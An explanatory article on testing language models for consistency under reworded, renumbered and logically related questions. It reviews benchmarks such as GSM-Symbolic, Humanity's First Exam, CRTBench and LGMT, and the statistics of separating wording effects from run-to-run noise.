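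The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine errors and 38% to be false alarms. They had taken three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. The 62% is therefore an average over types of test, and the share of all violations that were real could be higher or lower. For individual relations and tasks, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%.

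Faulty follow-ups were the most common cause of false alarms. Some were meant to keep the answer the same but changed the source too much, and others were meant to change the answer but changed the source too little. Comparing free-text answers caused many of the rest. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the software didn't recognise that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same thing. When asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could correctly say "son" one time and "successor" the next. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another produced no false alarms of this type, because the model had only three possible answers.

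Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 failing tests nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. They concluded that randomness was not a major concern, but the other 38% failed in five or fewer. They also didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which may have passed by luck.

Repeating a test does not show whether the test is sound. Of the genuine errors, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty follow-ups. A badly rewritten question has the same flaw in every run, so the most repeatable violations may include many false alarms.

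### How much disagreement is noise?

Rerunning failures shows how often they recur, but not whether the change of wording caused them. To determine that, the tester needs to know how often the model gives conflicting answers when the wording stays the same.

Suppose a model answers yes with probability p to each of two wordings, and each run is independent. It can disagree with itself in two ways: yes then no, with probability p(1 − p), or no then yes, with probability (1 − p)p. The total is

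disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The model fails 18% of the pairs, and these are real violations, but the wording does not cause them.

The remedy is to ask each wording twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with 25 judges and two wordings, then compared agreement between the wordings with agreement between repeats of the same wording. After this correction, rewording still reduced agreement on all four of their tasks.

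For yes-or-no questions, a little algebra shows what the subtraction measures. Let the probability of yes be p for wording A and q for wording B. The two wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Repeats of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) and repeats of B with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average of the two is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this baseline leaves

excess disagreement = (p − q)²

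| Chance of yes, wording A | Chance of yes, wording B | Disagreement between wordings | Disagreement between repeats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| 90% | 70% | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Because the difference is squared, a sizable effect can look small. A rewording that lowers the chance of yes from 90% to 70% adds only four points to the disagreement rate, bringing it to 34%. With 100 question pairs, the margin of error on that rate is about nine points either way, so a test this small would probably miss the effect.

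Noise can also hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model always says yes to wording A and no to wording B, but a faulty setting replaces half of its answers with coin flips. Its probability of saying yes becomes 75% for A and 25% for B. Disagreement between the wordings then exceeds disagreement between repeats of the same wording by only 25 points, down from 100. In a pilot study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a wrongly set parameter added enough noise to hide the whole effect they later reported. They therefore draw no conclusion about wording when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

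Another option is to ask each wording several times and compare the majority answers. If the model answers yes to either wording with probability 0.9, the majority of five runs is yes 99.1% of the time, and disagreement between the wordings drops from 18% to 1.7%. This isolates the effect of wording better, but it no longer shows how often someone who asks each wording once would get conflicting answers.

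### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, or piece of text. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so identical questions should get identical answers. Zhou and colleagues set temperature to zero to rule out random variation, except in reasoning models, whose providers restricted the setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on each task because users cannot set its temperature.

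Even where temperature zero is available, the answers can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to how servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks.

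The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. Then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. When the company made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. Testers who use a commercial service usually can't make that change.

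Testers therefore have to measure the baseline at temperature zero too. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at this setting, the share of distinct responses from GPT-4o mini was 0.24 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.57 when it changed slightly. Without the repeated prompts, all of the 0.57 would have looked like sensitivity to wording. These figures count any difference in the text, so many of the distinct responses may have given the same answer.

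*M-GATE* (2026) argues that temperature zero is still useful because it confines the variation to the few items on which two options are almost equally likely. But with paired questions, temperature zero can turn a tiny difference between wordings on such items into complete disagreement. Suppose a model that answers in one word has a 51% probability of saying yes to one wording and 49% to the other. At temperature zero, with perfectly reproducible calculations, it always says yes to the first and no to the second. Repeated runs of the same wording never differ, so the excess disagreement is 100 points. If the model instead samples its answers according to those probabilities, the excess is 0.04 points.

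## Rewording a question without changing its answer

Once testers can separate the effect of wording from the noise between runs, they have to choose which changes to test. Researchers have paraphrased questions, renamed the people and objects in them, reordered the facts, changed the layout, added irrelevant facts and put in new numbers. All of these changes except new numbers normally leave the correct answer the same.

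### Same answer or only the same method

Suppose a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the source question asks what a 60-minute call costs. The answer is $31. This is a simplified version of a problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). A tester could change it in six ways:

| Change | Follow-up question | Correct answer |
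|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Charges" becomes "costs", and "What does the call cost?" becomes "How much will the caller pay?" | $31 |
| Renamed entity | The phone booth becomes a hotel phone | $31 |
| Reordered facts | The later rate comes before the earlier one | $31 |
| Changed layout | The two rates appear as a bulleted list | $31 |
| Irrelevant fact | "The booth is 12 years old" | $31 |
| New number | The call lasts 40 minutes | $21 |

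For the first five changes, the tester only has to compare the two answers. The sixth keeps the method of solution but changes the correct answer, so giving the same answer twice is a sign of error. Different answers could still both be wrong, so the tester needs a new answer key. Mirzadeh and colleagues get one by turning each problem into a template that software fills in with new values to produce the matching answer.

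Some changes to the numbers in a question still allow a check without an answer key. For example, if both rates double, the model's new answer for the cost must be twice its first answer, whether or not the first was correct.

### Paraphrases and prompt formats

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased factual questions, to test BERT and its relatives, the small models that CheckList had tested a year earlier. These models frequently contradicted themselves when the same question was worded differently, according to *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026).

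In 2023, Sclar and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the format of the prompt around it. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, cite this work for the finding that superficial formatting changes can cause very large changes in accuracy, regardless of the problem's difficulty. The effect does not seem to depend on a model's family or size.

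A tester who wants to measure the effect of rewording a question has to keep the rest of the prompt fixed, because changes elsewhere can also affect the answers. In one experiment, researchers put eight worked examples before each mathematics problem, a common way of showing a model what kind of answer to give. When they reworded the solutions in those examples but left the problems unchanged, Llama 3 8B became much less accurate and often returned no answer at all.

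### New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. Because the problems are public, models may have seen them in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 of them and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. In a separate test they added a fact that seemed relevant but wasn't. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

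| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Accuracy stayed close to the original score when only the names changed, and dropped more when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much each model's score varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems, with a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst sets for Phi-3.5-mini. They suggested that the models were reproducing solution steps seen in training rather than reasoning.

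The variation is weak evidence for this. A model that gets each problem right with probability 0.82 will average 82 correct answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or 3.8. Among 50 sets of 100 problems, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 17 points between the best and worst scores.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this point and applies the same reasoning to the drop in accuracy. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, but a score of 88% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the drop could be due to chance. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. Analyzed together, the models showed weak evidence of a general decline.

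Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant because their test treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact. They accept that the results are not significant if that score is only an estimate. Treating it as an estimate seems better if the claim is about school mathematics in general rather than those 100 problems.

Each new problem shares a template with an original, and some templates are harder than others, so a statistical test that ignores the pairing discards information. In a third analysis, Długosz and colleagues accounted for the difficulty of each template and reanalyzed the results for 20 of the models. Eight showed a significant change, before any correction for the number of models tested.

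The new numbers were also larger. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys in total, while the new versions could have between 100 and 500. Longer calculations give a model more chances to make a mistake, even if it has chosen the right steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues judged the difference too small to matter, but Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger numbers across the whole set. When they controlled for this shift, the change remained significant in only four of the eight models.

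They then had the eight models write short programs and let a computer do the arithmetic. The effect of larger numbers disappeared. Phi-2's accuracy also stopped dropping, which suggests that it had mostly been choosing the right steps but getting the arithmetic wrong. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models are small and old by now, but changing the numbers in a question still tests arithmetic as well as method, and the tester has to separate the two.

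### Irrelevant facts

The drops in the last column of the table are far too large to be due to chance. The post that questioned the other results found these drops significant for all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

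Whether a fact is irrelevant is sometimes debatable, though. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with irrelevant facts were never released, so the study used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. It found a drop similar to the original on the 945 usable problems.

They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each added fact was irrelevant, and it approved only 117. One rejected fact was that reviewers had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could change his total. On the 117 remaining problems, the models scored zero to two points lower than on the same problems without the added fact, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

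The paper presents this as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. But GPT-4o was also in the original study, and the paper tested the version current at the time, which showed almost no drop on the filtered problems. The main difference is therefore in the problems, not the models. The filter may also have been too strict, since it kept facts that are very easy to ignore, such as that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. A second judge, Claude Opus, approved about three times as many problems, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

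Ambiguity can't explain every failure in the original study. The kiwi problem, for example, has no reasonable reading in which small kiwis don't count as kiwis. The original problems remain unpublished, so it is impossible to say how many were that clear.

### Humanity's First Exam

The largest recent test of rewording is *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with a source question and three variants. The tasks are meant to be easy for people, such as counting mugs in a picture, following an arrow or sorting a list. To make the variants, the researchers renamed things, reordered clauses or changed details of a picture. Some variants have a different answer from their source, so every question has its own answer key. A model that makes the same mistake throughout a family therefore fails,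 even though it would pass a pure consistency check.

Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models. Their main score is the chance that a model gets 16 runs right, four on each question in a family. If c of the six runs on a question were correct, the chance that four runs drawn at random from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This gives 1 for six correct runs, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. The score for the family is the product of the four questions' scores. A single wrong answer in 24 runs thus cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

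The top five models got 96% to 98% of single runs right. On whole families they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% on single runs and 18.6% on whole families.

A family score of 85.8% sounds poor next to 97%, but it is much better than independent errors would produce. If a model had a 97% chance of success on every run, regardless of the question, it would get all 16 right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models do better because their errors cluster, leaving most families untouched. The published scores also show where the clustering happens:

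| Model | Single runs correct | Expected family score if all 16 runs were independent | Expected family score if only the four questions were independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

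The fourth column is the measured chance of getting one question right four times in a row, raised to the fourth power. This is close to the actual score, so nearly all the clustering of failures is within single questions. A model that fails a question once tends to fail it again, but is only slightly more likely to fail the other three in the family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question.

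This is a good reason to test with variants, because a tester who tried only one question from each family would often miss the one the model gets wrong, however many times they repeated their question. It also suggests that the models usually have the required skill, since they answer three similar questions correctly.

A model may fail a variant for reasons other than its wording. Different models tend to fail the same question, and in one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The researchers checked that family and found the variant's logic consistent and its answer unambiguous. Still, a small change to a picture can make an object harder to see, which makes the question harder.

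A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model gave nearly the same figure. The most common perception errors were misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on families without pictures and 64% to 89% on families with them. More reasoning before answering helped much less with pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks when it went from low to high reasoning effort, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

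The exam provides less evidence about logical reasoning, because only two of its 136 families test logical deduction. The broader category of reasoning and language has 18 families, so even the best score there, 88.9%, has a margin of error from 72% to 100%.

As with AdaTest, the failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. At least one of five models had to fail each source question at least once in four runs, and at least one of seven had to fail each variant. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so they were not used for this selection. But they come from the same three companies as the models that were, and may share their predecessors' weaknesses.

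People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people tried each source question, and after the researchers removed questions that fewer than three of them solved, 90.8% of the remaining answers were right. Nobody tried whole families repeatedly. If human errors were independent, a person with that success rate would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time, so a model's family score of 85% doesn't mean it is less reliable than a person.

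### Eight versions of 19 problems

De Zarzà and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to science and mathematics problems in March 2026. Each model answered one prompt at a time, though they call the models reasoning agents. Each problem had eight versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts reordered, a longer one, a shorter one, one set in an exam or textbook, one set in a business, and one that added a contrast with a different scenario. The last was a stress test, because the contrast could change the problem's meaning.

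Their main finding was that larger models were less robust. They called a response stable if its score changed by less than 0.05 between versions. For the three families with two sizes of model, the shares of stable responses were:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% (30B) | 69.7% (235B) |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% (70B) | 67.1% (405B) |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% (20B) | 64.5% (120B) |

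Only Qwen3 fits the claim. Hermes 4 fits it if we instead measure the average size of the change in score, but the results for gpt-oss contradict it on both measures.

The study also had only 19 problems and ran each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changes may be noise. It used a small language model to score how closely the text of each response resembled a reference solution, rather than checking whether the answer was right. Like LLMORPH's similarity scores, this score can miss a change of answer. The study therefore shows that some models' explanations vary more than others', but not whether their conclusions vary.

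The contrast with another scenario lowered every model's score, by 0.088 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.449 for the larger gpt-oss model. As with the kiwis, part of the drop may be a reasonable response to information that seemed relevant.

### Why wording matters

A program that computes call charges gives the same result whether the call came from a booth or a hotel. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains why a language model's answer might change with such details. Developers first train these models to predict the next word of text, mostly from the internet. McCoy and colleagues predicted that this training would affect every task the models perform. Accuracy should be higher when the task is common, when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, and, to a lesser degree, when the question is probable text.

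"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on tasks in which the probability of the text should be irrelevant. One task was to decode a message by moving each letter 13 places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was an ordinary sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

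Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. In a cipher only one message fits, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But a model's estimate of fit is imperfect. Suppose it assigns the right message 0.9 for fit and a wrong one 0.1, and the wrong one is 20 times as common. The products are then 0.9 and 2.0, so the wrong message scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

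The frequency of the task has a similar effect. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying 328 by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder for a person who knows the method, but GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Probability helps explain the results on rewording. A paraphrase changes how probable the question is, and new numbers change how probable the answer is. McCoy and colleagues found that the answer's probability affected accuracy more than the question's did, which fits the GSM-Symbolic finding that new numbers hurt accuracy more than new names. But larger numbers are also harder to add, so the larger drop in GSM-Symbolic could come from less probable answers, harder arithmetic or both.

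Training a model to reason before it answers weakens these effects, but they persisted in o1-preview, the first such model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. Even where accuracy was the same, as with acronyms made from the first or second letters of words, the rarer task took far more reasoning, a difference that comparing only final answers would miss.

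### Which errors rewording exposes

Rewording a question is a good way to expose memorisation, because a model that has learned a published question together with its answer may fail when the wording no longer matches. Changing the numbers is a stronger test, because the memorised answer is then wrong. Current models still make a similar error. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed.

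Rewording can also expose shortcuts, rules that link a surface feature of the question to an answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models often multiplied when a question contained the word "discount", whatever the context. A paraphrase without that word would remove the cue and might change the answer.

A change exposes a shortcut only if it affects the feature that the shortcut depends on. Suppose a model subtracts whatever number comes with the word "smaller". A tester could rename Oliver, turn the kiwis into plums and swap Friday with Saturday in the list of facts, and the model would pass every check by giving the same wrong answer, 185. Deleting the clause about the small kiwis would change its answer to 190, and the tester would know that something was wrong even without knowing the correct answer.

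## Negation, implication and other logical relations between questions

Tests based on logical relations can catch some errors that a model repeats however a question is worded, because the related question may require a different answer or involve a different fact. They can also make a failure easier to interpret. For example, if two questions differ only by the word "not", the tester knows where to look for the cause.

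### Seven relations and what they rule out

| Relation | Source question | Follow-up question | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is an albatross an organism? | Is an albatross not an organism? | Yes to both, or no to both |
| Double negation | Are cats mammals? | Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals? | Different answers |
| Implication | Is Rex a dog? | Is Rex a mammal? | Yes, then no |
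| Contraposition | Is every dog a mammal? | Is everything that is not a mammal also not a dog? | Different answers |
| De Morgan's laws | Is it false that Ann and Ben both came? | Did at least one of Ann and Ben stay away? | Different answers |
| Transitivity | Is every poodle a dog? Is every dog a mammal? | Is every poodle a mammal? | Yes, yes, then no |
| Reversal | Is Ann Ben's parent? | Is Ben Ann's child? | Different answers |

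Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both albatross questions in an experiment cited by the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025).

De Morgan's laws cover a "not" that applies to a whole "and" or "or" statement. The table has an example with "and". For "or", denying that Ann or Ben came means that Ann did not come and Ben did not come.

Contraposition and reversal are both easy to confuse with invalid inferences. "Every dog is a mammal" does not imply "Every mammal is a dog", which is false. Swapping the names in "Ann is Ben's parent" also makes it false unless "parent" changes to "child". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a careless swap may test whether a model reverses statements it shouldn't.

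Some relations are much easier to satisfy by luck than others. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers. Negation forbids two of these pairs, while implication forbids only one. Transitivity forbids one of the eight possible sets of three answers. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measure the difference as

informativeness = −log₂(share of possible answer sets that satisfy the relation)

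A model that guesses at random passes half of all negation checks, three quarters of implication checks and seven eighths of transitivity checks. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of these rates gives 1 bit for negation, 0.42 for implication and 0.19 for transitivity. Implication checks have a further weakness, because a model that wrongly answers no to "Is Rex a dog?" passes whether or not it says Rex is a mammal.

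### BeliefBank

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) used logical relations to correct a model's answers as well as to test them. The system stored the answers in a memory and checked them against implications that people had written. When answers clashed, a weighted MaxSAT solver searched for the resolution with the lowest total penalty. The system then included relevant stored answers in later questions to the model.

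Suppose a model answers that a swallow is a bird, with a confidence weight of 0.9, and that a swallow has no wings, with a weight of 0.6. The rule that birds have wings has a weight of 1. Leaving the conflict carries a penalty of 1, reversing the first answer 0.9, and reversing the second 0.6, so the solver reverses the second answer to say that a swallow has wings. If the two confidences were swapped, it would reverse the first answer to say that a swallow is not a bird, and the answers would satisfy the rule but both be wrong.

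In a controlled experiment, the system made the answers more consistent and more accurate. Later work reduced the need for handwritten rules or moved the rules into training. ConCoRD (2022) used a second model to find relations between candidate answers. LoCo-LMs (2025) trained the language model itself to satisfy logical constraints, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

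### The reversal curse

A language model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time. It correctly answered reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", 33% of the time.

Part of that gap may instead arise because OpenAI trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. When a writer for the news site The Decoder asked about Pfeiffer's son, GPT-4 declined on privacy grounds.

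An experiment with invented people avoids this problem. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how the researchers had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, paired them at random, and trained models on sentences linking them. One sentence stated that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Given only the description, a trained model was no more likely to produce her name than a random name. Owain Evans, who led the project, reported no improvement between models with 350 million and 175 billion parameters.

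These failures concern facts that a model learned in training. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Telling a model that Ann is Ben's mother and then asking it to name Ann's child therefore tests reasoning, while a question about a celebrity's mother also tests recall.

A failure of recall may not be a consistency violation. If a model names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but answers "I don't know" when asked who her son is, the two answers don't contradict each other. Naming a different son isn't a contradiction either, since she could have several. To force a contradiction, the tester would have to ask whether Cruise is Pfeiffer's son, but that question supplies the name the model failed to produce.

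Later research supports the view that the problem is recall. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled sets of facts to separate the effect of word order from that of the relation's meaning. It traced the failures to word order and found that models trained on both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

Several changes to training reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on both ordinary text and reversed text in which names stayed intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50%.

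But a model can pass a reversal check without deriving one direction from the other. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models trained to fill in hidden words, which also helps with reversals. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

### CRTBench

Gu and Chen published CRTBench in July 2026. It has 350 question families, 50 in each of seven categories. Each family has a source question and four follow-ups. The follow-ups include contrapositives, double negations and, as a control, sentences in the passive voice, which changes the grammar but not the logic.

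A family counts toward the main score, "family consistency", only if every answer matches an answer key, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, so answers that agree with each other but are wrong do not count.

These are some of the results, in per cent. The fourth column is the source score raised to the fifth power, which would be the expected family score if all five questions were equally hard and errors were independent. In the last three columns, a model has to get both the source question and that column's follow-up right.

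| Model | Source questions | Whole families | Expected for families | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 94.6 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 69.2 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
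| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 93.2 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini's family score of 60.3% is far below the expected 94.6%, so the follow-ups must be harder for it than the source questions. GPT-5.4 without reasoning also scores below its expected score. The other rows exceed their expected scores, so the gap between their source and family scores could come from having five chances to fail.

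Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, not surface changes, cause the inconsistency. GPT-5.4-mini's results strongly support this: it scored 72.4% on contrapositives and 98.7% on the passive voice. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost equally well on both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher on contrapositives.

The contrapositive column also mixes logical operations. In one family of questions about whether cats are mammals, the follow-up labelled "contrapositive" is whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. That question tests negation, and it has no "if–then" rule to form a contrapositive from.

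More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's family score on nested negations from 50% to 94% and on conditional fallacies from 84% to 98%, but lowered it on quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") from 92% to 20%. These changes cancelled out, leaving the overall score at 86.6%. Without the quantifier families, the overall score would have risen from 85.7% to 97.7%.

### Does "all" imply "some"?

With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, all incorrectly according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute these answers to excessive caution about valid inferences involving "all" and "some".

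Some of these inferences are valid only in certain logics. In Aristotle's logic, "All unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorns have horns. In modern first-order logic it does not, because the sentence is true even if no unicorns exist. Under the modern rule, "Cannot be determined" could be a defensible answer to a question that moves from "all" to "some". The paper doesn't print any of its quantifier questions, so readers can't tell how many depend on which logic is used.

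The published counts limit how much the labels could matter. The answer appeared on 24 source questions, 38 double negations, 26 negations and 26 quantifier rewrites, which leaves only five on contrapositives. If the model applied the modern rule throughout a family, it would give this answer to all five questions, so it can have done this in at most five families. It answered every question correctly in another ten. If the follow-ups preserved the logic of their sources, at least 35 of the 50 families would therefore contain a contradiction, even if the tester ignored the answer key and checked only whether the answers agreed.

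Other labels are also disputable. In one family of questions, the premises are that dogs are mammals and that a certain animal is a mammal, and the model must decide whether the animal is "necessarily a dog". The answer key accepts only "No". A model that answers "Cannot be determined" may have avoided the fallacy but read the question as whether the animal is a dog.

The supposed negation in that family asks whether we can rule out that the animal is a dog, and the correct answer is again "No". The question is not a true negation of the source question, so an automatic check that expected opposite answers would wrongly flag correct answers as inconsistent. The researchers avoided this error by labelling each follow-up separately.

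### Twenty relations from first-order logic

Unlike CRTBench, LGMT needs no answer key, because it checks only whether a model's verdict on a puzzle stays the same when the puzzle is changed in a way that preserves its logic. Zhou and colleagues, who published it in May 2026, defined 20 relations, generated 76,298 pairs of puzzles, and tested six models on a sample of 3,091. One relation didn't apply to any of the puzzles, so the results cover 19.

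The relations fall into four groups:

| What changes | Example | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
| Names or properties | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33.1% |
| The logical form of a statement | "If P then Q" becomes "not P, or Q" | 24.8% |
| The arrangement of the premises | Repeat a premise or change the order | 16.3% |

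Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall violation rate, at 20.8%, and DeepSeek Reasoner the highest, at 29.4%. Rearranging the premises caused the fewest violations in every model. The order of the two groups with the most violations, renaming and changing the conclusion, is less certain, because renaming caused more in four of the six models.

Repeating a premise changed the verdict in 15.9% of pairs. The study did not measure how often verdicts change when an identical question is asked again, so some of these violations may be noise, which can persist at temperature zero. The higher rates for the other groups are better evidence that logical changes affect the models. The violation rates also leave out pairs in which both verdicts match but are wrong.

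The researchers audited 360 of the 4,613 violations to find out how many were real. GPT-5.4 first checked whether each follow-up matched its logical formula and flagged 54 cases. People then examined these 54 and found five false alarms, four from faulty translation and one from a misread answer. Nobody checked the 306 cases GPT-5.4 approved, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher than the reported 1.38%.

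The paper's main example of a renaming failure appears to be a false alarm that this audit could not catch. In the source puzzle, a text summarization model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the other premises rule out every type except supervised learning. The model under test correctly concluded that supervised learning was used. When abstract symbols replaced the properties in the follow-up, the model under test changed its verdict to "Unknown".

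"Unknown" is the correct answer to the follow-up. The conclusion requires at least one algorithm to exist, but the formal version of the premise states only that anything used to train the summarization model is a machine learning algorithm. Like the sentence about unicorns, this premise would be true even if nothing had been used to train the model, and no other premise establishes that something was. The model's output included the same explanation.

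The error arose when someone translated the original English into logic, before LGMT changed anything. The audit compared follow-ups with their formulas, so it would not have caught this error. If other source puzzles have the same flaw, some of the renaming violations come from models reasoning correctly about a different puzzle.

### Implication in token probabilities

Richardson and colleagues tested implication using the probabilities that pretrained models assign to the next word. For example, they took the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a" and converted them into estimates of whether the model treats each word as an acceptable ending. If "dog" is acceptable, "mammal" should be too.

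Let p be the estimate for "dog" and q the estimate for "mammal". The implication fails only if "dog" is acceptable and "mammal" is not, so, treating the two as independent, the probability that it holds is

1 − p(1 − q)

A model passes if this exceeds 0.75, the value when p and q are both one half.

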